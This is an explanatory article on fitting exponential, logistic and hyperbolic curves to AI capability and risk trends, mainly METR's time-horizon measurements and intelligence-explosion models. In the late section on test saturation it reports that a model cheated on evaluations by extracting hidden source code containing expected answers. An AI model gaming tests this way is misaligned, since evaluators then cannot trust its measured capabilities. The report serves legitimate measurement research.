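# Logistic and exponential curve models of AI timelines and risk trends: assumptions and fit

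## The curves and the processes that generate them

Forecasters of artificial intelligence often fit a curve to past measurements and extend it into the future. They do this for AI capabilities, for the risk of harm, and sometimes for people's trust in the systems. Most of the curves are exponential, logistic or hyperbolic. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles in equal intervals of time. Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, then levels off toward a fixed ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. Forecasters usually model falling quantities, such as accident rates, with exponential decay, in which the quantity halves in equal intervals.

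A forecaster has a rising series and wants to know when it will reach a critical threshold. Suppose the series stands at 1 today, is growing at a pace that would double it in a year, and the threshold is 100. On an exponential curve, it reaches the threshold in 6.6 years. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 110, it takes 10 years, and with a ceiling of 90 it never gets there. On a hyperbolic curve, it takes 5.3 or 2.6 years, depending on how strongly the growth feeds on itself. All of these curves start at the same level and growth rate, so the forecaster cannot choose between them from those two numbers alone. Some idea of the process that generates the series can help, because each curve follows from an assumption about how growth depends on the level.

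### A series to keep in mind: the 50% time horizon

One widely used measure of capability is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can be expected to complete half the time. The research non-profit METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The task length at which that curve passes 50% is the time horizon. (The fitted curve happens to be logistic, but its horizontal axis is task length. It has no bearing on whether the horizon itself grows logistically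 over the years.)

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works alone, and the system is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score them, so METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours.

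METR (2026) puts the historical error in these measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, and higher for models near the top of the range its tasks cover. For a time, METR treated any reading above 16 hours as unreliable. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in November with new capability evaluations, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that successive doublings of task length are unequal steps in difficulty. The analysis partly uses item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together from right and wrong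 answers.

### Exponential growth: constant reinvestment

Write x for the level of the quantity, t for time, x₀ for the level at the start, and x′ for the speed at which x changes. Exponential growth is then

x′ = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀ exp(kt).

The constant k is the proportional growth rate per unit of time, and exp(kt) is 2.718… raised to the power kt. The doubling time D satisfies x(D) = 2x₀, so exp(kD) = 2 and D = ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. D doesn't depend on the starting level x₀, so an exponential takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000.

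Growth is exponential when a constant share of what exists goes into making more, and each unit put back yields the same return however large the total has grown. Animal populations with room to spare grow this way, with the growth rate k equal to the birth rate minus the death rate. A company would grow exponentially if it spent a fixed share of revenue on computing power and each extra unit of computing power always brought in the same extra revenue, though the second condition is harder to meet.

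### Logistic growth: a limited resource

The logistic equation adds a brake:

x′ = kx(1 − x/L), with the solution x(t) = L / (1 + ((L − x₀)/x₀) exp(−kt)).

In the logistic equation, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), L is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never passes. While x is small relative to L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at rate k. As x nears L, that term approaches zero, and so does growth.

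The inflection point is where the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down, so x′ is largest there. Expanding x′ gives kx − kx²/L, which peaks where its derivative with respect to x, k − 2kx/L, equals zero, at x = L/2. The curve reaches this point at time ln((L − x₀)/x₀)/k, and the second half of the S is the first half rotated 180° about it.

The essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* uses an infectious disease to explain why logistic growth slows. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population, and meets them equally often. Early on, nearly every friend an infected person meets is still healthy. Once half the population has caught the disease, only half of those friends can still catch it, so the growth rate relative to the number infected has halved. The limited resource is uninfected people or, for a new product, customers who have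 not yet bought it.

The essay describes those assumptions as unrealistic, because friends cluster and people change their behaviour during an epidemic. Other assumptions produce different slowing effects, including one that is absent at first and appears late, and each yields a different S-shaped curve. All of these curves are called sigmoids. In the logistic curve, the slowing effect strengthens in exact proportion to the level, so a forecaster who chooses it assumes that proportionality as well as a ceiling.

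### Hyperbolic growth: a product that speeds its own production

Raise the power of x slightly above 1 and the behaviour changes completely:

x′ = kx^(1+ε), with the solution x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε).

Here ε > 0 sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. The bracket in the solution shrinks steadily, and x becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at the blow-up date T = 1/(εk x₀^ε). The two hyperbolas in the opening example, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, blow up after 14.4 and 2.9 years respectively.

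Going from x to 2x takes (1 − 2^(−ε))/(εk x^ε), so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. That is 93% as long with ε = 0.1 and half as long with ε = 1. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time.

A process of this kind needs a product that speeds its own production. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells. Suppose AI systems do all the research that keeps computers getting faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and computer speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This is the hyperbola with ε = 1. Among other things, the example leaves out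 that in practice each doubling of chip performance has taken more labour and capital than the last.

### Decay, with and without a floor

Risk and distrust enter forecasts as quantities that ought to fall. Exponential decay only changes a sign:

x′ = −kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀ exp(−kt).

Setting x to half of x₀ gives the half-life, ln 2 / k, by the same algebra as the doubling time. Exponential decay occurs when a process removes a fixed share of what remains in each period. Engineers who find and repair a tenth of the outstanding faults every month produce this curve, provided the last faults are as easy to find as the first and nobody adds new ones.

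People usually do add new ones. If fresh faults arrive at a constant rate c while engineers go on removing the share k, then x′ = c − kx. Call c/k the floor, F, and the equation becomes

x′ = −k(x − F), with the solution x(t) = F + (x₀ − F) exp(−kt).

Only the part above the floor decays, and ln 2 / k is the half-life of that excess. The floor can matter more to a forecast than the decay rate. If an incident rate starts at 100 a year and has a half-life of one year, it reaches a target of 5 a year in 4.3 years without a floor. With a floor of 4 it takes 6.6 years, and with a floor of 6 it never reaches the target.

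A "convergence model" plots capability, risk or trust curves on one time axis and forecasts a date from the point where they meet each other or a critical threshold. The term is descriptive, and the field has no established name for these models. They often express risk as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. The date depends on every growth rate, ceiling and floor in the model. When curves for two different quantities meet, it also depends on how the modeller scaled them, since hours of task length and percentages of trust have no natural common unit.

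### Growth rate against level

The early parts of all three growth curves look much alike on an ordinary chart of level against time. They can be told apart by plotting the proportional growth rate, x′/x, which is the speed of growth divided by the level, against the level. For real data, this rate can be estimated from two neighbouring readings by subtracting the logarithm of the earlier from that of the later and dividing by the time between them.

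| Curve | Growth rate x′/x | Plotted against the level | Time to reach level M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | k | flat | ln(M/x₀) / k |
| Logistic | k(1 − x/L) | falls in a straight line, to zero at the ceiling | ln[M(L − x₀) / (x₀(L − M))] / k, if M is below L |
| Hyperbolic | kx^ε | rises | (x₀^(−ε) − M^(−ε)) / (εk) |
| Exponential decay | −k | flat, below zero | ln(x₀/M) / k |
| Decay to a floor | −k(1 − F/x) | below zero, and shrinks to zero at the floor | ln[(x₀ − F)/(M − F)] / k, if M is above F |

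The logistic line meets the vertical axis at k and the horizontal axis at L, so a straight line fitted to good data would give both parameters. For the hyperbola, logarithmic scales on both axes turn the rising curve into a straight line with slope ε.

Detecting a logistic slowdown early takes accurate data. When a logistic series reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate has fallen by only 10% from its initial value. Calculating growth from neighbouring readings also magnifies their errors. If a time horizon doubles between two measurements but one of them is off by a factor of two, the calculated growth is either zero or two doublings. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more accurate than single readings, because errors in their scores tend to be correlated, but estimating the slope reliably still takes a long series.

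### When AI speeds up AI research

A rising line on that plot indicates superexponential growth, in which the proportional growth rate itself increases. The case that worries people is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part or all of the research that produces their successors. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the Forethought paper, argues that the evidence can't support fitting a hyperbola to such a process and treating the blow-up date as a forecast.

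He starts from models that economists have adapted to AI research. In one, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, progress in the efficiency of AI software depends on the amount of research labour, which is itself AI and so grows with efficiency. Progress slows because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort, and because new ideas get harder to find. With computing power held constant, the equation reduces to the hyperbolic form, with ε equal to λ − β, where λ (at most 1) measures how much extra researchers contribute despite duplication and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time. In an earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson concluded from the evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing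 returns.

Ord has two objections to inferring a vertical asymptote from this. One is that faster-than-exponential growth must reach infinity in finite time if it follows a power law, but not if it follows certain other equations. A curve reaches infinity in finite time only if the times it needs for each small gain in level add up to a finite total. For x′ = x log x, that total is infinite. The level grows as an exponential of an exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but never reaches an asymptote. Ord also gives the simpler example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Its growth is superexponential, but if the pattern continues, it never reaches infinity in finite time.

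Ord's other objection carries more weight. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but research happens in cycles in which a system helps to design a better one, engineers build and train it, and the new system helps to design the next. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. If it is fixed, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote however large the gains become. The same holds if the cycle shortens but never drops below some minimum. An asymptote requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Cycles lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on would meet this condition because they add up to one year, but cycles of a half, a third, a quarter and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit. If the cycles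 do shrink fast enough, there is an asymptote even when each one adds only a single unit of improvement.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI improvement cycles can shrink towards zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. He therefore sketches an intelligence explosion in phases. Progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work and the cycle shortens, growth becomes superexponential. Once the cycle can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, provided that each cycle still multiplies capability by a similar factor. Finally, capability nears a ceiling, perhaps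 set by hardware or training data, and growth levels off as in a logistic curve.

The minimum cycle time is an engineering judgement that nobody has measured, and it changes the forecast date less than one might hope. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the doublings last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. This removes the asymptote at year four, but the series still passes 1,000 times its starting level after about 4.3 years and a million times after 5.1. Ord similarly warns that a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

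METR spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published its findings in November 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and called that figure uncertain. Human researchers still direct the work. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the supporting reasoning from the public version, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes.

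That is decent evidence that a product is speeding its own production, but weak evidence for any particular curve. The finding is only two growth rates, one before October 2025 and one after, and a hyperbola, a double exponential or two exponentials joined at a corner could all fit them. A record of generation times would help more, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report them. Such a record could include dates like those in The Indian Express, which reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October. The dates don't show whether each model did much of the work on the next, as generations in Ord's sense would.

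### Fitting a curve and testing it

Fitting a curve means choosing its parameters (k, L, ε and the rest) so that it passes as close as possible to the data. In-sample fit measures how close it gets to those same data. An out-of-sample test compares the fitted curve with data not used to choose the parameters, either because the forecaster set them aside or because they did not yet exist. Forecasts are always out-of-sample. A curve with more parameters can always fit the original data at least as closely as a simpler version of itself, so a good in-sample fit is easy to get.

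*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that S-curves often fit past data very well but tend to predict poorly unless the data already cover both sides of the inflection point. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a recent example from AI. A team at Wharton fitted several curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026, and the next model released did not follow the path the team thought likely.

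The longest-running test of a hyperbola began outside AI in 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population in *Science*. They argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population could grow faster than an ordinary exponential allows. According to International Business Times UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), they fitted the formula to 24 population estimates covering some 2,000 years, and it predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster chose that date, his 115th birthday, at least partly as a joke.

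The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency that the curve agrees extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Its out-of-sample predictions for the 1970s and 1980s were also closer than many of the demographers' own projections. From about 1993 the population fell below the curve, as birth rates dropped to a little under half their 1960 level. The economist Javier Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics, but thinks it was a mistake to treat a temporary phase of demographic change as a permanent law.

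## How the unit of measurement decides the shape of the curve

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike the population in von Foerster's failed forecast, which is counted in people. Researchers report capability as a percentage of test questions answered correctly, as task length or as points on an index, and this choice alone can make the same progress look logistic, exponential or linear.

### One process in three units

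Suppose an AI system with a time horizon of h hours succeeds on a task that takes people t hours with probability

p = h/(h + t).

When t equals h, p is one half, by the definition of the 50% time horizon. If we also assume that the horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every 4 months, the formula gives the success rate on 8-hour tasks.

| Months | Doublings of the horizon so far | Time horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
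|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 hours | 20% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 16 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 5 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 24 | 6 | 64 hours | 89% |
| 36 | 9 | 512 hours | 98% |

The number of doublings rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, and the success rate follows a logistic curve. The success rate is exactly logistic because the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal h/t, where h is the horizon and t is the fixed task length. The log-odds are therefore ln h − ln t, which rises by ln 2 every four months. Any probability whose log-odds rise at a steady rate r obeys p′ = rp(1 − p), the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1.

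That ceiling exists because a test score can't exceed 100%. The inflection point falls in month 12 only because the tester chose 8-hour tasks. With 64-hour tasks it would fall in month 24, and with 1-hour tasks it would fall at the start.

Changing the unit doesn't change the date on which a series crosses a threshold. The horizon reaches 8 hours in the same month as the success rate on 8-hour tasks reaches 50%. But the unit does affect forecasts, because continuing the trend means something different in each unit. In the first year the success rate grows 4.5-fold, from 11% to 50%. Extending that growth exponentially gives 225% a year later. Extending it as a straight line gives 89%, which happens to be right because the logistic is symmetric, and then 128% the year after.

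Real figures raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the first rate doubled while the second grew by a factor of 2.7. The odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. Under the formula above, the horizon would have doubled every 4.6 months based on the shorter tasks, or every 3.8 months based on the longer ones. Someone could use these four rates to argue either that the agents improved equally at both lengths or that they improved faster on the longer tasks.

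### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's estimate uses the same formula with one extra parameter. Its Time Horizon 1.1 test suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

1. METR times people. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid times and uses an expert's estimate.
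2. Each AI system attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve to each system's passes and failures: p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). It chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task from a large family, because similar tasks carry overlapping information.
4. It reads the horizons off the curve. The 50% horizon is h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and for any other success rate p the formula is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

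The slope parameter β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In the worked example β is 1, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. At β = 0.6 it is a tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the β = 0.6 case, with a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic function of task length, not calendar time. Nguyen and Fithian point out in their reanalysis of METR's data that the model does not use the systems' release dates. METR adds the dates afterwards, when it plots each system's horizon against its release date. The exponential growth on the chart is therefore an empirical pattern, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge.

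The slope, β, affects how steeply the pass rate rises over time. If β were 0.6 in the worked example, success on 8-hour tasks would start at 22% instead of 11% and reach 78% instead of 89% after 24 months. The halfway point would still fall in month 12, and the horizon would still double every four months.

METR estimates its uncertainty by randomly sampling its data, first by task family, then by task, then by attempt, and repeating the fit on each sample. Its estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original work, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

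### How far the method moves the estimate

In early 2026, METR found that its fitting code mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry then looked for other choices that might have as large an effect. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so the fewest tasks beyond its reach to constrain the curve.

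| Change to the method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use one slope for all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for noise and leave out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better record surprisingly gives a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet AI systems occasionally fail them. If a system passes only 90% of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9%, that curve is a very poor fit, so the fitted curve is shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and with no tasks above 30 hours, there is little data to correct this. It also makes the 80% horizon too short. When Barry replaced the failures on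 short tasks with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

He tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with thicker tails, curves that allow for a small failure rate on even trivial tasks, and methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable choices differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. To compare the methods, he removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with one slope shared by all the systems predicted best on both of his measures of error. The data on any one system seem too thin to estimate its slope well. If all systems do share the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate.

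The human times are noisy as well. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, just as the top scorers in a single exam tend to have had some luck. Barry added noise to the data, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to data without noise. The result suggested that correcting for the noise would shorten the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

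Most of these variations stay within METR's published intervals, and Barry thinks task selection matters more than any of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, gives an example from the earlier version of the suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, and although there were only six of these, the failures pulled the whole curve down.

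If every system's horizon were wrong by the same proportion, a forecast would change little. The exponential would shift up or down without changing its growth rate, and with a four-month doubling time, cutting every horizon by a third would delay each date by a little over two months. But the errors differ between systems. Barry found that noise in the task times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would lower only the latest horizons, so some of the recent growth may come from the measurement. Kwa passes on a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because most of the longer tasks have no human times, a consistent error in METR's estimates of their length could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

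### Does the choice of hours create the exponential?

In the same post, shash42 makes a more basic objection, that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the way METR fits its curve. He recovered the trend using only each system's overall score, the list of task lengths and an assumed slope of 0.7, ignoring which tasks the system had passed.

The arithmetic partly supports his argument. If a test's tasks are spread evenly over doublings of length, from one second to 30 hours, they cover 16.7 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon raises the overall score by about 6 percentage points. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as a steady doubling of the horizon. METR's suite behaves much like this. As one commenter on the post observed, OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, and this nine-point rise appears on METR's chart as roughly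 a tripling. A chart of the raw scores would have supported the claim that a year of enormous spending had brought little improvement.

However, the conversion cannot make the scores rise. If AI systems had stopped passing new tasks for a year, the horizon would not have changed either. The exponential growth also does not depend much on the logistic curve. A METR employee replied that he had replaced the curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth.

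The conversion into hours depends on longer tasks being harder for AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicts whether a system succeeds. The commenter shash42 found the relationship convincing only for tasks under a minute. Another commenter tested this by leaving out the set of very short tasks. Without them, average success fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 when they were included. Task length explained less of the variation in success, 51% instead of 83%, but a METR author replied that this happens whenever the range of lengths is narrower, even if the relationship is unchanged. The nearly identical slope supports METR on this point.

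The exponential form comes largely from measuring in hours on a test built to span many doublings, while the steadiness and speed of the growth come from the AI systems. Neither measures how much more useful a system has become to a user. The METR author guessed that an assistant with twice the horizon might speed up work by only a factor of 1.2 on tasks far longer than it can manage alone. It would need help half as often, but each intervention would take longer because there would be more unfamiliar code to understand.

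### Unequal steps between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, which gives each system an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, and relates them by

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − βθ.

A second curve converts task length, measured in human time, into difficulty. METR's method requires this curve to be a straight line when length is on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, provided that difficulty never decreases as tasks get longer.

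The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 30-minute task from this suite is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

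When difficulty rises slowly with task length, steady progress can look like a burst. Suppose, for illustration, that the step from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks were only as hard as one ordinary doubling. A system whose ability improved steadily would then increase its time horizon fifteenfold in one doubling time. The chart would show growth nearly four times as fast as usual, even though the underlying ability had not accelerated.

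Their model predicted better than METR's on all twelve measures of accuracy when they split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Part of the improvement comes from accounting for how repeated attempts tend to agree. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were, so eight attempts provide much less information than eight separate tests.

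The gain is concentrated in systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding matters much more for reading the early part of METR's chart than for any recent horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities without converting them to hours. After they shifted and stretched the scale to match METR's, the abilities lay almost exactly on METR's horizons, closer than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method uses a system's results across all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one region barely affects it. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may inadvertently have been measuring ability. If so, the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means that ability has risen by about the same amount each year, like the column of doublings in the worked example.

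The conversion curve matters more for forecasts, because they rely on the part of it beyond the measured tasks. None of those tasks is longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight-line relationship must continue past that point. If month-long tasks turn out to be only slightly harder than week-long ones, horizons will grow superexponentially even while ability improves at its old pace. If they are much harder, horizon growth will slow, and a forecaster could mistake the slowdown for an approaching ceiling. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project's well-known timelines model is sensitive to this. Its parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

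Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. The choice of tasks matters even within AI research. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that systems manage far shorter tasks in daily work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He attributes the gap to benchmarks being weighted toward tasks that a program can score. His comparison is at 80% success, so the slope of the success curve also affects it, but it is a good reason not to apply an hour figure from one set of tasks to another.

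### An index with no outside unit

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids the problem of human time by leaving it out of its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index also uses item response theory, but it combines results from many benchmarks and does not tie ability to hours or to anything else outside the tests. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this lets Epoch use far more data but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

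The best scores on the index have risen in roughly a straight line. This is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because if each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, a steady gain in ability produces both trends. But the index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch could add 100 to every score, or double them all, without changing any prediction about which systems pass which questions. So a 10% higher score doesn't mean a system is 10% more capable, and a doubling time for the index would be meaningless.

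Comparisons of speed stay the same when Epoch shifts or stretches the scale. If scores rise twice as many points a year as they used to, they will still do so afterward. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace is one such comparison, but it depends on which systems are included. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The finding also assumes that a point near the top of the scale is worth as much as one further down.

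In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) says that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting the wall" need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. He argues that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, but a small step in the score could be a large step in what the system can do, or the reverse.

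Item response theory offers a partial answer. If its equation holds, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any given question by the same factor. The units are then equal in terms of test results, but not necessarily in terms of scientific discoveries, profits or danger. Lewis's argument is therefore a strong objection to claims about the shape of progress in general, but a much weaker one to a forecast of when a system will pass half of a specified set of tasks.

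### When a test runs out of hard questions

A fixed test can also make progress appear to stop. In the worked example, the horizon grows eightfold between months 24 and 36, but success on 8-hour tasks rises only from 89% to 98%. If 5% of the tasks are faulty and impossible to pass, the score rises from 84% to 94% and then flattens at 95%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 95% would fit those scores very well, but the ceiling would result from the faulty tasks rather than a limit on AI ability.

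Results for tasks of different lengths can help distinguish the two cases. When a test runs out of hard questions, success flattens first on the easy groups of tasks and keeps rising on the hard ones. Between months 24 and 28 of the example, success rises only from 98% to 99% on 1-hour tasks, but from 50% to 67% on 64-hour tasks. If the technology had stopped improving, all the groups would level off together. This check works only if the test includes some tasks that the best systems still fail, and a saturated test has hardly any.

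As a system nears the top of a test, its score flattens, but its time horizon becomes unstable because a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If a system passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. When Barry left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because this removed its strong results on the five AI research problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

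METR has tried to keep its tests ahead of AI systems by adding harder tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and recalculated the horizons of 14 AI systems. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Cheating has also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some attempts, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. In September, METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five selected tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

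The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the systems remain weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

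## Curves fitted to AI capability data

Much of the published argument over the shape of AI progress relies on one small dataset, METR's time horizons. Different people have fitted an exponential, a logistic curve and several hyperbolas to it, and each reported a good fit. A good part of their disagreement comes from differences in which AI systems they included and how they measured error.

### A straight line through the logarithms

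METR's own trend is the simplest:

ln h = a + b·d,

where h is a system's 50% time horizon and d is its release date. Ordinary least squares chooses a and b to minimise the total squared gap between the actual and predicted logarithms. A straight line in logarithms is an exponential in hours, so the horizon doubles every ln 2 / b. In the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR used 12 frontier systems, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. The doubling time came out at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

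The line fits closely, with an R² (the share of the variation in the logarithms that it accounts for) of at least 0.96 in all of METR's variants. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute the exponential but cite an R² of 0.98. Even at 0.98, the typical miss would be about half a doubling, or 40%, if the horizons were spread evenly across the almost 12 doublings from 2 seconds to 110 minutes.

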